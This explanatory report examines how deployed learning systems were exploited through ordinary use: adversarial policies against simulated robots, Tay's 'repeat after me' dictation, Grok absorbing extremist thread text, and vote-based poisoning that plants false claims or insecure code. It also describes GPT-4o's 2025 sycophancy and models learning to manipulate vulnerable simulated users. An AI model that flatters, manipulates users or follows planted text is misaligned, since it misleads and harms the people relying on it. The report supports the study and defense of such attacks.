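# Deployed learning systems exploited through ordinary use: the cases and what they show

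## What counts as exploiting a system by ordinary use

A person can make a camera-guided robot do the wrong thing by altering the pixels in its camera feed, so that its software receives a picture of something that isn't there, or by walking in front of it. Hardly anyone has the access needed to alter the feed, but a person can walk in front of the robot without any access to its systems.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies attempts to make learned systems fail, have tried both attacks that tamper with a system's input and attacks that only change its surroundings. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), the attacker injects prepared patterns into a robot's camera stream and switches between them to steer the robot in real time. *EnvTrap* (2026) allows the attacker only to move objects before the robot starts, without altering its software, sensors or instructions.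 The robot can still do something hazardous, because it carries on with its usual action after the new layout has made that action dangerous.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) drew the same distinction for cars and markets. A pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera picks up, but only by doing something physical. They can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in other traders' data feeds, but can't edit a third party's orders. A natural observation is input that reaches a system through its usual channels because someone acted in its surroundings. An attacker limited to natural observations is weaker than one who can edit data, but far more people are in a position to attack this way.

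### Where the line runs

A deployed learning system is one that learns at least part of its behaviour from data and that the public, customers or opponents can reach. Spam filters, chatbots, game-playing bots and robotaxis all qualify. A permitted action is anything that the system's interface or surroundings let any user do, such as making a legal move, sending a message, casting a vote, publishing a web page or stepping off a kerb. An action can be permitted in this sense even if the company's terms of service forbid it. An exploit is a repeatable way of using permitted actions to make the system fail at its task. If a chatbot gives an absurd answer once in a thousand times, that is an error, and a user has an exploit only if they know which sentence produces it.

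This definition excludes break-ins, though the boundary is not always clear. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) finds it unclear whether the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who fool a model without breaking into the computer that runs it. Its most telling precedent is *United States v. Kane*, about a man who discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to hold him liable, because he had not circumvented any security. The machine had an ordinary software flaw and was not a learning system, so the case illustrates only the use of permitted actions. However, another court found a man liable for sending thousands of emails to a single address, even though anyone may send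 an email. The law takes intent and damage into account, so it doesn't follow the technical distinction between breaking in and ordinary use.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) uses only a technical test, sorting eleven kinds of deliberate attack by whether the attacker violates access or authorization in the traditional sense. Four do, including tampering with a model while a customer downloads it and exploiting conventional software flaws such as buffer overflows. Seven don't, including feeding a system bad training data and wearing specially made glasses to fool face recognition. Altering an image's pixels is also among the seven. It differs from the hijacked robot case because anyone may alter their own photograph and submit it to an image classifier, but the robot's camera feed belongs to somebody else.

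Misusing a system that works as intended is also not an exploit. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to polish a scam letter, when no restriction prevents it, has misused the chatbot, but polishing letters is what it was built to do. The distinction is less clear when the maker has tried to prevent the misuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a separate category, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get round the owner's restrictions on a system's use. By the definition above, a reliable trick for doing this is also an exploit, because refusing certain requests is part of the system's task.

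Winning alone does not count as exploitation. Someone who beats a chess program by playing better chess has only shown that the program is the weaker player. A good test is whether the winning method also works against other opponents. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites an extreme case from the board game Go, in which opponents trained specifically to beat programs stronger than human champions won more than 77% of their games against those programs but lost to ordinary amateurs. Researchers call the strategy of such an opponent an adversarial policy. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and an adversarial one is found by searching for whatever beats one particular agent rather than for general skill.

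### Evasion, poisoning and whether the model is still learning

An attacker can harm a learned system through permitted actions in two ways. In evasion, the attacker chooses inputs that a trained model handles wrongly, without changing the model. In poisoning, the attacker supplies data that the model later learns from, which changes its behaviour. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls these "exploratory" and "causative" attacks. It traces both to an assumption in many learning methods that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker can break this assumption by manipulating either set of data.

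Evasion can be very low-tech and require no knowledge of how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Poisoning takes more patience. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur can't tell the two messages apart. If it learns from the harmless one that these words are fine, the sales pitch gets through later. A spammer can also do the reverse, mixing ordinary words into obvious spam until the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Both attacks work only if the filter retrains on the planted messages in time.

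How a model can be exploited through ordinary use depends on whether it is fixed or learns online. A fixed model's parameters do not change while people use it, so nobody can poison it by talking to it. But an exploit against it keeps working until the owner changes something, and the attacker can practice beforehand because the model's behavior stays the same. A model that learns online is updated by its users' inputs while it is in service, so one group of users can spoil the system for everybody else, and the damage lasts after they leave. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. Their real examples are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and they blame continual updating in all three.

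Many systems fall between the two. A model may stay fixed for months while its owner collects feedback (users' votes, reports or ratings) to train or adjust the next version. The gap between collecting and retraining can also be short. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said it retrains its suggestion model on what users accept and reject. It reported releasing new versions frequently throughout the day and receiving over 400 million requests daily. It called this unusual, because most providers of language models train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor reported that user feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Someone trying to poison such a system would not have to wait long, though one user's feedback might have little effect among 400 million daily requests.

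### The laboratory result

Gleave and colleagues worked out what an attacker can do with only natural observations. They treat attacker and victim as the two players of a Markov game, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state $s$, the attacker's current action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's current action $a_\nu$. A transition function $T$ gives these chances, and a reward function $R_\alpha$ gives the attacker's payoff at each step.

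In general such games are hard to solve, because each player's best move depends on what the other is learning to do. Gleave and colleagues remove that difficulty by supposing that the victim's policy, $\pi_\nu$, stays fixed. The victim then picks its action from the same probabilities whenever it meets the same state, written $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and its behaviour can go inside the rules of the game:

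$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

In words: when the attacker acts in a given state, what happens next is whatever the original game would produce once the victim has made its usual response. The reward function shrinks in the same way:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$$

The attacker's payoff for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the payoff of the original game with the victim's habitual move filled in. This makes the victim part of the environment and leaves a problem for one player, a Markov decision process. The attacker looks for the policy that earns the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Standard reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, can tackle this problem without any knowledge of the victim's parameters.

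The assumption of a fixed victim is realistic for safety-critical systems, because their developers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also prevents attackers from poisoning it through retraining, but it lets attackers who want to evade the model work against a version that doesn't change.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, which means practising against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Self-play is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can't exploit an equilibrium policy, but self-play doesn't always reach one. In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.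 A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversary trained against a runner whose policy was frozen won 86% after 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the training the victims had received.

The adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted heap, and the runner falls over even though the adversary never touches it.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would throw the runner off. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of the time. (The same two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out game, so strangeness alone explains much more there.) Gleave and colleagues then masked the runner's view by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a constant, typical value. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but a normal blocker's share of wins against it rose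 from 47% to 78%. These results strongly support their conclusion that the adversary wins through what the victim sees of it and not by blocking well. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the resulting circle of winners to rock-paper-scissors.

The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked very well against one victim, but it won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse again when both wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies, whose joint positions give the attacker fewer numbers to vary in the victim's input (15, against 24 for the humanoids). Still, Gleave's broader lesson holds. These agents did well on average against normal and random opponents, but their worst-case performance,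 against the opponent that suited them least, was very poor. A person watching would not have recognized an adversary flailing on the ground as the dangerous opponent.

Later experiments suggest that better training narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, methods that train two players against each other mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit than those from single-player training. Even so, a trained exploiter eventually beat the policies from every method more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports more encouraging results for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters trained against an early version of Solly gained about 1.0 units a round, while those trained against more advanced versions gained only about 0.25. These figures are lower bounds, since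 a better exploiter might gain more.

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious repair, training the victim against the adversary that beat it, and that adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner trained against the adversary alone lost its ability to handle normal blockers. One trained against both kept most of its skill, though a normal blocker now beat it 57% of the time. When they ran the attack again on the repaired runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had before the repair. The new adversaries won by lying flat and tripping the runner, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign, perhaps rightly, that the repair had at least stopped adversaries from winning just by confusing it.

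All of this happened in a simulator, to policies that anyone could download rather than to a deployed system. The attack also assumes unlimited tries against a victim that never changes. Many tries are practical in simulation, where training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. A person trying to confuse a robotaxi gets one attempt at a time, in traffic. A crowd can do better, particularly if its members share what they learn, as members of the public could when they played OpenAI's Dota 2 bots.

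An account of a real case has to establish several facts that were set in advance in the simulation. The first is what users could do, since a vote gives them different leverage from a legal move, and a case that involved a stolen password is not ordinary use. The second is whether the model was learning from its users or fixed. The third is how many tries and how many people the exploit took, because a trick that someone finds by chance in an afternoon is a different sort of threat from one that needs 20 million timesteps. The fourth is what each side gained or lost. Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains what the defender loses, but a prankster may gain only amusement while the company loses its product. The last is whether the repair stopped both the original trick and whatever people tried next.

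## Microsoft's Tay and two later chatbots

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the example people usually give of users corrupting a learning system, and Vassilev and colleagues list it among their real cases of poisoning. Users did get Tay to post racist things, using only tweets, but it is far less certain that Tay learned anything from them. In the usual account, Tay learned from the racist talk people fed it and within a day was producing its own, but many of its worst posts have a more mundane explanation.

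### From launch to apology

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) presents Tay as a test of whether the idea would work in a very different culture. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained Tay on anonymized public data and added material by professional comedians. Tay also had some prepared answers, including, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold.

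Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, compiled the most detailed timeline of what followed from public tweets and forum threads. The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 that morning on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people. They sent Tay abuse more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that any of them knew how it worked. By his account, they got little more than some laughs for almost six hours.

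At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/. Ottenheimer (2016) describes the procedure in *Repeat After Me*. The user sent the phrase, Tay agreed to do its best, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted that sentence under its own name. People then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that anyone who saw it would think Tay had come up with the sentence itself.

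Tay stopped tweeting just after midnight, about 16 hours after launch. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. Microsoft started deleting the most offensive tweets the next morning.

Microsoft gave two explanations on 24 March. In one, reproduced in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), it called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In the other, which appears in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The first explanation sounds like poisoning, while the second would fit a bot that repeats whatever people tell it to.

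On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology. He wrote that Microsoft had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one.

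### The evidence that users retrained it

Microsoft had advertised Tay as a bot that learned. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (as quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). One of Tay's developers made a similar boast to BuzzFeed on launch day (Walker, 2016). Lee wrote in the apology that Microsoft chose Twitter because it hoped the AI would get better through "increased interaction".

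This is good evidence that Microsoft meant to learn from users, but it doesn't establish how, or how fast. The website's sentence ends by promising an experience "more personalized for you", and the developer was also talking about how Tay would speak to the individual user. A bot can adapt to each user separately, for example by remembering a name or a favourite band, without letting one user's abuse affect its replies to anyone else. Lee's sentence is ambiguous too, since it covers both Microsoft learning more and the AI improving. Engineers who collect conversations for the next version are also learning from interaction, but users can't corrupt the current version that way.

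The most explicit claim of poisoning comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE calls the case "Tay Poisoning" and describes it in four steps. Users reached Tay through Twitter messages. Tay used its conversations as training data, so users could influence it through what they said. They used "repeat after me" to dictate racist language to Tay, which also skewed its training data towards such language. Tay then began producing racist language unprompted, to innocent users.

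MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter of the case, which deserves some weight because only Microsoft could know what happened. But none of MITRE's four references is a log or a technical description of Tay. Two are entries in other AI incident databases, one is Lee's apology, and the last is the IEEE Spectrum article, which also describes Tay as "internalizing" the trolls' language and repeating it unprompted. MITRE's last revision of the case, in August 2025, added no firmer evidence. Vassilev and colleagues and others cite Tay as poisoning, but the number of such citations is a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

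Most of the direct evidence consists of offensive replies that nobody had dictated. In the best-known case, a user in an unremarkable conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". This is the only example IEEE Spectrum gives of Tay repeating what trolls had taught it. The Verge found others. When users tweeted the name "Bruce Jenner" at Tay, its undictated replies ranged from praise of Caitlyn Jenner as a hero to a sneer that she wasn't a real woman. Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said it loved feminism. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reports that Tay denied the Holocaust. In one such exchange, a user simply asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up.

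These replies rule out the simplest form of the opposing view, that every nasty tweet was an echo, but they don't establish that users poisoned Tay. Neither The Verge nor IEEE Spectrum traces the Gervais sentence to anything a user had sent Tay earlier. It could as easily be a clumsy join of phrases from the public data Tay was trained on before launch, which will have included plenty about Hitler. "It was made up" fits many questions, so it need not have been learned from users either. The swings on Jenner and feminism look more like a bot drawing on a large and contradictory stock of sentences than one pushed in a single direction by a campaign, though a partly successful campaign might look the same.

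### The evidence that they only dictated

Thomas himself first believed that users had poisoned Tay. He wrote that dictated text went into Tay's language system and became available for reuse, so the trolls strengthened it the longer they talked. He withdrew this later the same day, after looking for cases in which Tay reused a planted phrase and finding none. As far as he could see, Tay repeated the text once, straight after the command, and people then spread the result through retweets and screenshots.

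He revised his view again within hours, when he came across the Gervais reply and accepted that no command had preceded it. He thought it was a typical mistake for software that builds sentences from a large body of text, and less foul than the replies users had dictated. He concluded that persistent users can poison a chatbot, but that this wasn't the main cause of Tay's worst replies. He also pointed out that he had no access to Tay's code.

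His timeline partly supports him. If Tay had been learning quickly from its conversations, several hours of abuse should have made it steadily worse. Instead, by his account, the trouble grew sharply once people knew the command. This isn't decisive, because the instructions on 4chan presumably brought in more people as well as a better trick, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Tay turned offensive after "only a few hours" without saying exactly when.

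Thomas's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) traces the command to ALICE, a free chatbot with hand-written rules in a format called AIML. Each rule pairs a pattern in the user's message with a set reply. Thomas found entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public copy of ALICE's rules, and he inferred that Microsoft had built part of Tay on ALICE or something like it and had failed to remove an old feature.

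The match between Tay and ALICE is weaker than the title suggests. When Thomas tried the phrases on a working copy of ALICE, "repeat this" made it echo the rest of the message, but "repeat after me", the phrase that had worked on Tay, got only three dots. He could still be right that Tay descended from a modified version of ALICE, but chatbot authors had been writing rules of this kind for years, and Microsoft's engineers could have written their own.

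His more general argument is better. He reasoned that "repeat after me" is an order, and that software built to make conversation doesn't learn to carry out orders, so somebody must have written a rule. That inference was sensible in 2016 but would be a bad one today, because an ordinary language model will repeat a sentence on request without any special rule. Tay plainly had some fixed behaviour, such as the Garner replies. It also gave several people almost identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games. Thomas attributed those answers to a rule, while the Washington Post's Abby Ohlheiser suspected that Microsoft's staff had started editing Tay's tweets during the day.

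Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who had drawn attention to the command before Thomas did, makes the strongest claim. He says he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". In his view Tay "wasn't being taught" at all, and Microsoft had shipped a bot with a back door that let users dictate its tweets. He published only a small sample, which he says was not random, and he doesn't explain how he sorted the rest. Elsewhere in the same piece he attributes every objectionable statement to dictation. He also says The Verge searched the same tweets and reached the same conclusion, but The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying and added that Tay seemed to be absorbing some of what people told it.

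Still, the two agree that many of the tweets that made Tay famous were sentences that users had written and Tay had posted back. That is an exploit, but it has very little to do with machine learning. A bot with no learned parts would have failed the same way, much as the poker machine in *United States v. Kane* paid out to anyone who pressed the right buttons.

### What the logs would settle

Users do poison chatbots. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot, lets users teach it what to reply, and Thailand banned it in 2012 after users had taught it obscenities and criticism of leading politicians. That was four years before Tay, so the risk was already known. During the arguments over Tay, a hobbyist on the forum Hacker News described a bot that turned "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. The developer checked the logs and traced the racism to one particularly vitriolic person. The bot kept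 producing racist replies until it had learned other words, and it still produced them occasionally months later.

Nobody outside Microsoft can do the same for Tay. Someone with the logs could search for parts of the Gervais sentence in Tay's pre-launch data and in everything users sent it on 23 March. They could put the same question to copies of Tay as it was that morning and at midnight, and compare the answers. They could also check whether "repeat after me" was a written rule and whether dictated sentences were added to the material Tay used to compose its replies. Without this evidence, it is reasonable to think that dictation accounts for much of the worst output and that retraining is possible but unproven.

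Microsoft was publicly embarrassed and lost the product, while the users gained some amusement. Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on once, during a test on 30 March. It tweeted about smoking cannabis, got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, and went offline again. Its successor, Zo, ran from late 2016 to 2019 and, according to IEEE Spectrum, shut down conversations about politics and religion. If a user persisted, it left the conversation. Blocking topics works the same way whether a user dictated the offensive sentence, trained the bot to produce it, or found that the bot could already produce it, so this repair doesn't show what Microsoft thought had gone wrong.

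### Lee Luda and the sentences it started with

Offensive replies that users did not dictate are weak evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can be released with offensive sentences already in it. This happened in South Korea five years after Tay. Lee Luda was a chatbot from Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It opened on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 and drew about 750,000 users in roughly three weeks. Members of several online forums traded tips for getting it into sexual conversations. It also made contemptuous remarks about lesbians and disabled people, among others, and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

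Like Tay, Luda had the persona of a young woman, produced bigoted output after forum users baited it, and was quickly withdrawn. But in this case a regulator, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, examined the system. It found that Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 people who had used the company's apps, one of which analysed couples' chats and gave advice about love. Luda answered users by picking sentences from a store of about 100 million that women in their twenties had written.

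A user who got a hateful remark out of Luda had therefore chosen only the question. A stranger had typed the answer earlier, to a partner or a friend, without knowing that a chatbot would use it. If a question reliably brought out such a remark, the user had an exploit. This was evasion rather than poisoning, because the people who supplied the bad data weren't attacking anything. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, did intend to train on what users said to Luda, but said that human labellers would first mark what was acceptable.

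Tay also started with a large body of other people's writing. Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered this text, but nobody outside the company can check how well. If Luda could insult lesbians without users teaching it to, Tay could also have connected Gervais with Hitler without being taught to.

Luda also harmed many people who had never spoken to it, because some of its replies contained names and other details from the private messages. In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,000, for using the messages in this way without proper consent. The fine was not for anything offensive that Luda had said. Scatter Lab relaunched Luda with a new model in 2022, and in 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay damages to some of the people who had sued over their messages.

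### Grok and the posts around it

In July 2025 users influenced a chatbot's replies in a different way, through its context. A language model's context is the text it is given when it writes a reply, and it shapes that reply without changing the model's parameters. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X when they mention it in a post, and it reads the surrounding thread to answer. Anyone who can post in a thread can therefore add to Grok's context.

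On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in several replies, made insinuations about a Jewish surname and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off Grok's text replies on X that afternoon. Four days later it apologized and explained that an update late on 7 July had brought back old code, which for 16 hours made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On this account, nobody had retrained Grok, and users did not need to dictate its replies. They could put extremist text in a thread, or find a thread that already had some, and ask Grok to join in.

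A competing explanation blames the standing instructions xAI gave Grok, which the chatbot received along with every user's message. Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. The company removed the line on 8 July. In its own explanation, xAI largely conceded that instructions were to blame. The old code had restored lines telling Grok to tell it like it is, not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through experiments, including removing parts of the instructions. Such experiments are a better kind of evidence than anyone has offered for Tay, although xAI did not publish the results.

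Musk described the problem differently, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which puts the blame on users. Some of them deserve it, since many people tried to get worse replies once the first ones had spread. But a bot instructed to match the tone of a thread is following xAI's instruction when it matches the tone of a vile one. The 16-hour window doesn't account for everything either. TechCrunch had reported on 6 July, the day before the faulty update, that Grok was telling users about the influence of "Jewish executives" in Hollywood. Most likely, users' posts and xAI's instructions both mattered, and the instructions gave the posts much of their effect.

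The three routes differ mostly in whom the user's words affect and for how long. When someone dictates to a bot, it repeats the words once, in reply to that person, and the harm depends on who else can see the reply. Tay's replies were public. When someone trains a bot, the words affect its replies to strangers until the owner finds the bad data or goes back to an earlier version. Votes can have the same effect, as ChatGPT's users later demonstrated. Text in the context affects whoever asks the bot about that thread or page, and the effect should stop when the bot no longer reads the text.

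The problem can continue when a chatbot's output becomes part of its later input. xAI removed the old code and rewrote the instructions. On 9 July it released a new model, Grok 4, and within days people noticed that it sometimes answered "Hitler" when asked for its surname. xAI said that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the jokes about MechaHitler. The company fixed that too. In November 2025 users got Grok to say that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and to give him other absurd praise. Musk again said that people had manipulated it, this time by "adversarial prompting".

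## ChatGPT and the thumbs-up data of 2025

Most chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. The votes don't change the current model, but if the company trains its next version on them, they can change the replies every user gets. This effect is slower than the one users are usually said to have had on Tay.

### From a vote to a new version

A company can train a chatbot directly on users' votes, or it can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would vote on a reply. In the second method, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

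*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this on its Meta AI chatbot. Users could put a heart on a reply, and did for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. They then trained versions of a large Llama model with this reward model and two others, which scored helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). Predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 led to 9.7% more hearts than a weight of 0, and a weight of 0.3 led to 28% more.

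The version with the heaviest weight also said goodbye too much. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. No single heart would have looked wrong, but the share of replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye several times in a row. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

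### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

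A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If training adds the votes with a weight of $w$, the honest reply scores $0.8 + 0.4w$ and the flattering one scores $0.6 + 0.9w$. The flattering reply scores higher when $w$ is above 0.4, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

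The votes' share of the blame is less certain. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". An outside summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, simplifies this to overtraining on votes. That is plausible, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger when developers train models on people's preferences. Training the same update without the vote signal would test this directly, but neither post-mortem reports such a test.

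A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Their reaction was weak reassurance, because such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among their measures, and the model had just been trained to win those votes. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this "the wrong call".

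By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The rollback completely repaired the model itself, because returning to the old parameters discards whatever the new ones had learned. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let behaviour problems block a release, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

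ChatGPT's users voted for replies they liked, as OpenAI had invited them to do, and nobody attacked the system. The episode is good evidence that votes can change a product used by hundreds of millions of people if the company gives them enough weight. It does little to show that a few hostile users could do the same, because the change came from a preference for agreement that a great many voters shared.

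Votes from a small group of users can still change how a model treats that group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on votes from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An attacker who wants to mislead other people, however, needs the effect to spread beyond the attacker's own conversations.

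### Planting a claim by voting for it

An ordinary user can't write the chatbot's replies, so someone who wants to plant a false claim must get the model to state it and then vote for that reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and answer with one of two sentences. One describes a "wag" as an animal from the African jungle that likes apples, and the other states that a wag is not a recognized species. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model answers with the first sentence.

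The attack uses a coin flip so that the model produces the false sentence only some of the time. The attacker can't vote for a sentence the model never produces, and voting for one it always produces would teach it little, since training could hardly make that sentence more likely. When told to flip a coin, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and two much smaller open models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

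Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B, one of the small models, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attack. After training, it chose the false statement about wags in 51% of two-option questions, up from 5%. The figure was 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the attack.

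Adding ordinary votes did not help much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, because ordinary votes are about other subjects and don't counteract the false claim. If this holds at any scale, a large company can't rely on its honest users to outweigh an attacker. But they tested only up to 100 ordinary votes for each poisoned one.

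The attack was much weaker on open questions. When asked simply what a wag is, the model gave its normal answer, even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them from the attacker. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice results overstate how much the model would mislead them.

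Insecure code was the exception. The attacker voted for programs that included `verify=False`, a setting that stops a program from checking that it is talking to the real website. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model included this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. The insecure code is their most worrying result because it still runs and a programmer may not notice the setting.

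Most of these experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single likes and dislikes. With another method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. These figures are far below 51% and 65%, though they call the effects comparable.

### How far a real company's training differs

The experiment reproduced what an attacker can do more closely than what a company does with the votes. A script paired the prompts with prepared sentences and assigned the votes, so nobody clicked any buttons. The model then learned directly from the votes, without a reward model or a separate signal for helpfulness or safety. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the safeguards in commercial systems.

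In Meta's system, 200 hearts would make up 0.02% of the reward model's training examples, compared with 10% in most of Hillel and colleagues' tests. The reward model also scores only what the chatbot writes in response to other people's prompts. If the chatbot never describes wags as animals, there are no such answers for the reward model to score highly, so planting a new fact this way would probably be very hard. Planting a bad habit looks easier, since a chatbot that sometimes writes insecure code unprompted already produces answers that the reward model can score highly.

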